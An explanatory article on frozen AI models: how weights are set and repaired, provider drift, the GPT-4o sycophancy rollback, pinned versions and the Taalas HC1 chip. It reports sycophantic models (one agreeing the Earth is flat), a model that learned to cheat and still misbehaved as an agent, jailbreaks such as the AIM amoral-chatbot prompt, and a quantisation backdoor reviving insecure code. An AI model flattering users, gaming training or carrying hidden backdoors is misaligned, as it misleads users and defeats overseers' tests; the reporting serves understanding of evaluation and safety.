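# Frozen AI models: predictable behaviour, and flaws that cannot be patched in place

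## What can and cannot be changed in a deployed model

A frozen model is a deployed AI language model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, nobody can or will change. Most chatbots are frozen only between releases. Other models are frozen permanently, for example because a manufacturer has built the model into a chip or because thousands of strangers have copies on their computers. Test results from today will still describe a frozen model next year, but any flaws it had at release will also remain. Any fix has to be made outside the weights.

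### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The calculation is a very long series of multiplications and additions that combines the text with numbers called weights. A small model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights.

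The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. They teach it to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests largely during this stage.

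Using the finished model to answer people is called inference. Inference reads the model's weights but does not change them, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. A chatbot can still greet a returning user by name because the surrounding software gives the model stored text containing the name along with the new question.

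### Why a flaw is not a line of code

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines and rewrite them without changing the rest of the program. The essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* contrasts this with language models. A conventional program's vulnerabilities come from mistakes in its code, which might fill 50 megabytes. A model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of large parts of its training data, which runs to thousands of gigabytes.

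The weights that come out of training are no easier to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes them as a dense web in which each neuron (a small unit of the calculation) connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. For comparison, OpenAI's researchers trained small models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, then looked for the part responsible for one simple skill, closing quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a handful of connections that could do this alone, and the model failed at the task when they deleted them. An engineer might well find and fix a fault in a model like that. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and much of what goes on inside them is still unexplained. Dense models are also more efficient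 to run, and they are the kind people actually use.

To remove a fault from the weights, a developer has to train the model further, which can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound friendlier. They trained them on real conversations in which the model's replies had been rewritten in warmer language, with the content kept as close to the original as possible. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop on one test in the smallest model. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten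 in a cold, terse style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This suggests that the extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than from retraining itself.

Individual facts in a model can also be rewritten by altering its weights directly, but these edits can affect unrelated behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama model, including one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, often described entertainers as political figures, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that records only "yes" or "no" answers showed almost no difference between the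 original and edited versions. Fine-tuning can have similarly unexpected effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model on outdated bird names made it behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

Not every change has such wide side effects. Pope and colleagues ran the same comparison on a third party's model that had been fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They found almost no shift in its values or personality, only a mild loss of quality when it completed sentences about named people and things. So a narrow repair can have fairly narrow effects, but the developer cannot tell in advance whether it will. It has to test broadly enough to catch side effects like the one involving Albania. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that no firewall divides "safety weights" from "capability weights".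 No part of the model holds the safety training separately, so the developer cannot work on it in isolation.

### Jailbreaks and quirks

The flaws that turn up after release fall into two groups, and they call for different treatment.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a homework assistant that declines to write pupils' essays might still produce one if a pupil asks for a scene from a play in which a professor reads out an excellent essay on the causes of the First World War. Quanta Magazine reports that real jailbreaks have ranged from telling a model to ignore its safety instructions, which worked in the early years, to elaborate role-play over many messages. Researchers recently found that rephrasing a forbidden request as a poem can also work.

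A quirk is an unintended habit that appears without any attacker. One example comes from the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues. A user who is not trying to trick the model writes that they are feeling down about everything lately and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one says how sorry it is and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Jailbreaks differ from quirks in that an adversary adapts to each repair. If a developer reduces a quirk from one conversation in ten to one in a thousand, nobody tries to raise the rate again. But if the homework assistant stops writing essays for stage professors, the pupil will try a radio announcer. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares this to the arms race in computer security, where developers stop the specific mechanism of each attack while many similar routes stay open. A repair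 that is good enough for a quirk may therefore do very little against a jailbreak, even if the two flaws look alike.

### Four places for a repair

A repair can go into the weights, an adapter, the system prompt or a filter.

Patching in place, which means changing the weights of the model already in use, is the deepest and slowest repair. The developer can do it, and anyone else who has a copy of the model can patch that copy. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual rate of major new versions at one or two a year, with known safety gaps left open in between. Fine-tuning is much quicker than producing a new version, but because of the side effects just described, someone has to test the whole model again.

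An adapter is a small set of extra trained numbers used in the model's calculations alongside its unchanged weights. The most common kind is LoRA. Making an adapter takes much less training than changing the whole model, but it normally requires access to the weights, so it is a job for the developer or a technically capable customer. Arif and colleagues tested a close relative, a trained prefix placed before the user's text. For one version of Llama, the prefix was 0.003% of the model's size, small enough for a vendor to send to customers as a file, like a software patch.

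The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that whoever runs the model places before every conversation. Operators can add a line to suppress a known flaw, and this prompt fix can take effect within minutes because it only requires editing text. It is also the weakest of the four against an attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned, CyberScoop reports, that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and other material in a prompt. The operator's rules and the attacker's text reach the model as one run of tokens. Prompt fixes can also have side effects. In the preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used the system prompt alone to instruct two of the models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy still fell, though less consistently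 and usually by less than with retraining. Errors rose by as much as 14 points where users had stated a false belief.

Whoever runs the service can add a filter, a separate check that can block what goes into a model or what comes out. The filter is usually a trained classifier, which takes longer to set up than a list of forbidden phrases because somebody must collect examples and train it. A list takes minutes, and either is quicker than producing a new model. This is why a jailbreak can seem to be fixed almost as soon as it becomes known, as Quanta Magazine notes. The model still has the flaw, and the filter uses computing power and will sometimes block harmless requests.

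Whether a repair reaches copies already in use depends more on where the model runs than on which of the four repairs it is. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can apply any of them to everyone at once, or withdraw the model altogether. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a repair. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such updates work only if the people building on the model choose to adopt them. Filters are the least effective repair for downloaded models, because they sit outside the model and anyone who wants to remove them often controls the computer they run on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disabling them trivial.

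### Four ways for a model to be frozen

A hardwired model has its weights in the circuitry of a chip. The Canadian startup Taalas unveiled one in February 2026. According to the blog post *AI baked into silicon*, the manufacturer cannot update the etched weights to fix a flaw, though some memory on the chip allows small adjustments. On the other hand, nobody can copy a physical chip the way they can copy a file.

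An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse and colleagues call such a release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. The model is frozen only in the sense that the developer cannot alter the downloaded copies, so its flaws persist in every copy that the holder leaves unchanged. Holders can alter their own copies, and many do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

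Some models ship on devices with no network connection, perhaps because the data must not leave a building or because the internet is unreliable where the device is used. The weights are usually in ordinary rewritable storage, so a technician with a cable could replace them in an afternoon. Until someone does, the model stays the same as when it shipped.

A pinned version is a dated copy of a model on the provider's servers, such as OpenAI's GPT-4-0613, that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. The provider is still physically able to change it.

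Only the hardwired model is physically impossible to change. The downloaded copy and the offline device could be changed, but their circumstances keep them fixed, and the company chooses not to change the pinned version. A customer who relies on a pinned version therefore depends on the company keeping its word, while a customer with a hardwired chip could not install better weights even if the maker offered them for free.

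### What "predictable" means

The case for freezing a model is that its test results stay valid after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the normal life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the freeze comes before the evaluation, a government institute that tests the model before release is testing the same model the public will use. A model that went on learning from its users would come to behave differently from the one that was tested. For instance, if most people who argued with a refusal turned out to have good reasons, the model might gradually stop refusing, even though no one had attacked it. But freezing also preserves flaws. The Initiative acknowledges that a frozen coding assistant repeats its mistake on a customer's code even after the customer has corrected it a hundred times.

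When a model's weights are fixed, a test result still holds after release, but only for what was tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in real use. A jailbreak discovered two years after release would have worked during testing if a tester had tried it.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. This is called sampling. Engineers can turn it off by setting a value called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token, but in practice the answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman"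 at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The weights were identical throughout, but the server's load varied. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers. This slightly alters the rounding, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order never changed, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to finish a batch of work that had taken 26.

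A frozen model is predictable in the sense that the distribution of its behaviour is stable, even though individual answers can vary. A quirk that shows up in two conversations out of a hundred this year should show up about as often next year, provided that users ask similar things and the operator doesn't change the system prompt, the sampling settings or any filter.

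## When the provider changes the model: drift, the GPT-4o rollback and pinned versions

Most people use models that run on a provider's servers, where the provider can change them at any time. Companies that build on such a model send it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program communicate with another. Each request specifies the model by name, but the provider can change the weights without changing the name. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour drift.

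### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave both versions of each model the same questions from eight tasks, including mathematics, programming, medical exams and opinion polls. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit differences caused by random sampling.

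GPT-4 had changed a great deal in three months. In March it answered 97.6% of the poll questions, and in June only 22.1%, often because it now replied that it had no personal opinions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Individual answers could change even when average accuracy was fairly steady. GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different.

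Some of this could have been chance, so the researchers also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the poll. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the opinions changed.

A score could also drop because the model formatted its answers differently. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put three backquote marks before and after its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but they aren't valid Python. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% for March. A customer's program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working even though the code had improved.

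The prime number result drew the most criticism. The first version of the study tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But a model that always answers "yes" would get full marks on that test. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-4's default answer had changed, but it had never had much skill at telling primes from composites.

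Chen and colleagues' later figures, 84.0% and 51.1%, come from a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version still does better on this test, perhaps because many of the composites were even or ended in five, which made them easy to spot. The essay's test had left out numbers with any factor below 30.

The essay distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pre-training, from its behaviour, which the developer can alter cheaply and often by fine-tuning. On this view, the study found a large change in behaviour and no evidence of lost capability. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't help customers much because, as the essay accepts, a prompt that took weeks to get right can stop working whether the model's capabilities or only its behaviour changed.

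### Drift under an unchanged name

OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions. Changes are harder to detect when the label stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model). They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities always vary a little, partly because of the server-load effect described earlier, so the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts.

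The researchers found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the endpoints. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four involved open-weight models that companies were hosting for customers. Those customers might have expected these models to be the most stable, since the published weights are fixed. When the researchers asked about earlier shifts, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The method cannot identify the cause of a shift. It may be new weights, but *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also lists the software that runs the model, the routing of requests and the hardware.

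Providers also offer model names that point to different versions over time. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, for instance, was meant to let outsiders test the model then used in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of it from October 2025, using 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions. It compares the results with those of an existing benchmark, which had used the same 14 opening messages in August. In August, harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing, by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. This drift was an improvement, but it meant that the August result no longer described the model accurately.

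### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of an update going wrong is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI described in two post-mortems. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to the shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

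The fault came from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

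OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching flattery, because people may well like being flattered. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

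The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored use of the new version for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday 29 April.

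The case counts both for and against freezing. An update caused the fault, so a customer with a frozen copy of the earlier GPT-4o would have avoided it. But OpenAI could end the fault within days only because it could change the model. If it had built the April version into a chip, it could only have edited the system prompt, and the tendency to flatter would have stayed in the weights. Some operators rely on such prompt fixes for much longer than two days.

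In the rollback too, OpenAI replaced the April weights with an older set it had kept unchanged, rather than repairing them. A quick recovery therefore required both the ability to switch models and a frozen copy to switch back to.

### What a pinned version guarantees

A customer who wants to avoid surprises can request a pinned version by its exact name, but it's easy to pick the wrong name. On Google Cloud, gemini-2.0-flash-001 was a particular version, while gemini-2.0-flash was an alias, a name that Google can point to a newer version. In its *Changelog* entry for 24 November 2026, OpenAI announces that the alias chat-latest now points to a new model, and recommends the named GPT-6.2 models for customers' live products.

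Providers do not always promise that a pinned version will never change. Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change". The current policies of OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, are more specific about how a version is retired.

| Company | Notice before retirement | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity |
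| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | Google announces a date once the next stable version is out; previews get at least 2 weeks | Requests fail |

Anthropic also gives most of its current models a date before which it does not expect to retire them. For Claude Fable 5.2, the date is 9 November 2027.

These terms can change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice. Customers using Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down its dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six.

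A pinned version lasts roughly one to two and a half years. Google retired the first Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after releasing it. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when it is retired. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released and hopes to make old ones available again someday. Until then, customers can't use the retired models and researchers can't repeat their experiments on them.

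From the retirement date, a program that still requests the old version gets an error. The customer has to choose another model and test everything again. OpenAI's suggested replacement for the GPT-4o of August 2024 is GPT-6 Luna, so a customer who has avoided more than two years of small changes will get them all at once. OpenAI advises running typical requests through both models and comparing the results before switching.

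Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o shut down along with the original. On 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown, the last customers with access to OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning lose the ability to train new ones.

### How long a safety evaluation stays valid

Pinning matters for safety as well as convenience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a safety test stays valid only while the weights are unchanged. If so, every update calls for a new test. Regulators who approve software in one locked version rely on similar reasoning.

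The new test has to be broad even if the update is small, because of the side effects of fine-tuning described earlier. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to seek resources they didn't need and to comply with harmful requests unrelated to medicine. Correct advice had a far smaller effect. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single average across a wider set of questions did not reveal it.

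Kaplan's experiment also shows that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. One of his models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share rose. Operators often turn reasoning down or off to save time and money. If they do so after a safety test, the result may no longer apply.

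The software around a model also affects its behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents the two as the same model. The website may add its own system prompt and filters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. It also describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

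Giving a model new tools raises a similar problem, even if its weights are frozen. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot might later get access to a company's email, where it could send a bad answer to a client. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

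People also find new uses for the same model. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that many users had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test designed around homework and coding could have been accurate and still missed what mattered to these users.

Attackers change their methods as well. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to the March version of GPT-4, and it answered 21. When they added a popular jailbreak called AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, the same version answered 78. A tester who had tried only the plain questions would have reported 21, and that figure would have stayed correct for plain questions as long as the weights didn't change.

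The June version answered 31 of the questions with AIM, so a customer who had pinned the March version for stability would also have kept the weaker defence. But freezing a model makes later tests easier to interpret. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, a tester can try it on the exact model that people are using. Because the weights have not changed, any difference from the old results must come from the jailbreak or the setup.

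## A language model built into a chip: the Taalas HC1

The HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas, has its model wired into the hardware, so customers don't have to rely on a provider's promise to keep the model unchanged, as they do with a pinned version. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes that the company chose it because it was small and openly available, which made it easy to work with. He concedes that it is "clearly not on the leading edge".

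### Weights as wiring

An ordinary AI processor keeps the weights in separate memory chips and has to read nearly all of them for every token it generates. At the usual 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, can read 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can read the whole model about 300 times a second. This limits one user to about 300 tokens a second, however fast the processor's arithmetic is. *AI baked into silicon* puts the H200's actual speed at around 230 tokens a second. Providers usually serve many users with each pass through the weights, which raises the total output but doesn't speed up any one answer.

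Taalas avoids the fetching by storing each weight where the multiplication happens. It uses read-only memory (ROM), in which the circuit's layout encodes the data, so the factory writes the data once. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research design for a similar chip, notes that ROM can hold a bit with one transistor, while SRAM, the usual fast memory on a processor, needs six. In an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Bajic said that Taalas can store four bits and do the related multiplication with a single transistor, but he would not explain how.

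The HC1 also has some SRAM, which software can rewrite at any time. The SRAM holds any adapter and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it added a token.

The HC1 runs a single request so quickly that it does not need to group users' requests into batches. This might make its answers more repeatable by avoiding the server-load effect behind the differing Feynman texts, although Taalas does not advertise this as a benefit.

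### The company's figures

Taalas says the HC1 runs at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, measured with roughly 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 0.03 seconds. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, writes that he gave up on posting a video of the demonstration because it would have looked like a screenshot. Taalas ran the speed test itself, but it also opened a public chatbot on the chip, so users could easily have spotted an exaggeration.

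Its other figures are harder for outsiders to check. According to Bajic, an HC1 card uses about 200 watts, and a server with ten of them uses 2,500. Taalas also says it can turn a model it has never seen before into working cards in two months. It can do this because only two layers of the chip, both metal wiring, change from one model to the next. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chip has more than a hundred layers.

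Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when the HC1 appeared, and Willison took Taalas's next-generation plans as a sign of a long lead time. The delay doesn't disprove the two-month figure, because Taalas had to design the first chip from scratch. A better test would be how quickly it produces chips for other models.

### Room for added instructions

Prompt fixes take up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Bajic describes the HC1's window as configurable but gives no length. One can estimate an upper limit from the size of the chip.

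Llama 3.1 8B has to keep 65,536 numbers in the KV cache for each token of conversation, with two sets of 1,024 in each of its 32 layers. If each number takes one byte, 1,000 tokens fill about 66 megabytes. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and even on Bajic's account the weights must take up about eight billion of them. If all the others were SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit, the chip could hold the cache for about 14,000 tokens. Many of those transistors must be needed for other functions, so the real limit is probably much lower. Llama 3.1 can handle 128,000 tokens on other hardware.

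A prompt fix of 50 tokens should therefore fit, but an operator can't keep adding them. Twenty such fixes would fill the input that Taalas allowed in its speed test, leaving no room for the user's question. An adapter uses the same memory. A common size of adapter for this model contains about 42 million numbers, which at one byte each would take the space of 640 tokens of conversation.

### Why the original model's safety tests may not apply

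Taalas had to compress the model's eight billion weights to fit them on one chip. Meta published the weights with 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values. The HC1 stores some in 3 bits and others in 6, which allow only 8 and 64 values respectively. Bajic acknowledges that this rounding, called quantisation, makes the model's answers somewhat worse than they are on a GPU (the type of processor that usually runs such models).

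It could also change how the model responds to harmful requests. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three language models and tested them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs. Models rounded to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate rounding improved some scores for ethics and fairness. Rounding to 3 bits made the models significantly less trustworthy, and tests of ordinary performance did not reveal all of the damage. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, preserved trustworthiness less well than quantisation, and deleting half the weights was enough to cause a marked decline.

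These results show that a good score on general knowledge or mathematics is poor evidence that a compressed model has kept its safety training. They don't establish how safe the HC1 is, because it mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights and uses Taalas's own format.

One reason may be that late training often changes the weights only slightly. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines models that developers had trained to forget particular material. When the training method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained 21% of that material on average before their weights were rounded to 4 bits, and 83% afterwards. The training had shifted many weights so little that they rounded to the same values as before, which undid much of the forgetting. Rounding might weaken refusal training in the same way, but someone would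 have to test this, because refusing a request is a different skill from forgetting a text.

Someone can also deliberately make a compressed model behave differently from the original. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the model within those limits until the full-precision version behaved well. Anyone who tested that version would have found nothing wrong, but rounding it brought the insecure code back. There is no reason to suspect that Llama was tampered with in this way, but a company that etches a model from a less familiar source into a chip would have more cause to worry.

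As a precaution, engineers can test the rounded weights themselves on ordinary processors before they send the design to the factory, when a bad result would mean losing some time rather than a batch of chips. Bajic's post covers speed, cost and power, and reports no safety tests on the compressed Llama.

Some newer models would avoid much of the problem because their developers train them from the start with weights limited to a few values. Guan and colleagues built their design around BitNet b1.58 2B, a model whose two billion weights are each −1, 0 or +1. On standard benchmarks it matches a 16-bit model of the same size. A manufacturer could etch those weights without rounding them, so the chip would hold the same weights that were used in earlier safety tests.

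### What can still change after manufacture

| Part | Where it is | After manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's weights | Metal wiring | Fixed |
| The model's structure and the precision of its weights | Circuit design | Fixed |
| Adapter | SRAM | Replaceable |
| System prompt and conversation | SRAM, as part of the KV cache | Can change with every request |
| Filters, tools and stored documents | Software around the chip | Replaceable |

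The adapter is the deepest change an operator can make. *Taalas HC1* suggests that it opens up endless possibilities for somebody good at fine-tuning, even with an old Llama. Guan and colleagues use adapters more modestly in their own design, to customise the model and to correct its errors or manufacturing defects. They expect the base model to change only when the hardware does, perhaps once a year.

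SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the operator has to reload the adapter whenever the card restarts. If that step fails and nobody notices, users get the plain Llama, including any flaw the adapter was supposed to suppress. Anyone testing the safety of an HC1 service should therefore record which adapter was loaded, as well as the system prompt and filters.

To remove a flaw in the weights themselves, the operator needs a new chip. Even if Taalas's two-month figure is right, it excludes the time needed to retrain and test the model beforehand and to deliver and install the cards afterward. Until the new cards are installed, the operator has to rely on the replaceable parts.

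### In a data centre and in a consumer device

heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that Taalas is aiming the chips at data centres. A flaw in the chip is permanent, but it need not keep affecting users, because the data centre's operator can record what people ask, put a filter in front of the model, or unplug the cards and send requests to another model on ordinary processors. The last option would be slower and more expensive, but it's available immediately.

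*AI baked into silicon* describes possible uses in hearing aids and blood pressure monitors, where a flaw in the chip would be harder to recover from. The maker might have no record of how people use the device and no way to withdraw access. A device with an internet connection could still download a new adapter or system prompt if the maker had planned for it, but the maker would have to recall an offline device or hope that its owner replaces it.

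An attacker could also exploit the writable memory that makes such repairs possible. *AI baked into silicon* warns that someone with enough resources could use it to remove the model's safeguards, and that the method would then spread. A cheap device would probably contain too weak a model to help much with a biological weapon. The essay presents disinformation as the greater concern, because a few thousand hacked gadgets could produce text on the scale of a data centre. It concludes that manufacturers must test a model thoroughly before etching it into millions of chips, and adds that existing tests are far from comprehensive.

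The HC1 is unsuitable for a phone because it draws 200 watts and measures 815 square millimetres, about eight times the area of the main chip in a recent iPhone. Guan and colleagues' design is closer to what a portable device could accommodate. They calculate that it would use 5.33 watts and generate 3,306 tokens a second, running a model a quarter the size of Llama 3.1 8B. One use they suggest is in robots, which may need a new instruction every thousandth of a second, faster than a distant server could respond.

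### The sale to AMD and the next chip

On 6 August 2026 the American chipmaker AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas, but did not give a price. It completed the purchase on 17 November. AMD valued the deal at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock in a quarterly report cited by the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Up to $1.4 billion of this depends on certain conditions.

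AMD plans to build systems that combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, which can run any model. How it will do so was still unclear three days after the purchase closed, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026). The hardwired chip could handle routine requests and leave the rest to the GPUs. The GPUs could also take over if the hardwired model turned out to have a serious flaw. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD was buying the two-month design process as much as the chip.

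Taalas had meanwhile been working on a second generation, the HC2. It is meant to hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, compared with eight billion on the HC1, and to store them in standard 4-bit formats instead of Taalas's own format. That should reduce the loss of quality and would make published research on 4-bit models more relevant to the chip. Larger models would need several chips. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, would need at least 34, and the owner would have to replace all of them to change to a different model.

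In February Bajic said that Taalas planned to deploy a leading-edge model on the HC2 in the winter. Neither AMD's August announcement nor 박's report of the completed purchase mentions a finished HC2, so that deployment is still only planned. The HC1 with Llama 3.1 8B is still the example to use when judging the idea of building a model into a chip.

### How long a customer will want the same model

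The HC1's permanence matters less commercially if people are content with one model for a long time. The Next Platform argues that the gaps between major releases are getting longer and that people become attached to the models they know, as OpenAI found when it moved users to GPT-5. A customer might then reasonably order several hundred thousand hardwired chips, or even a few million.

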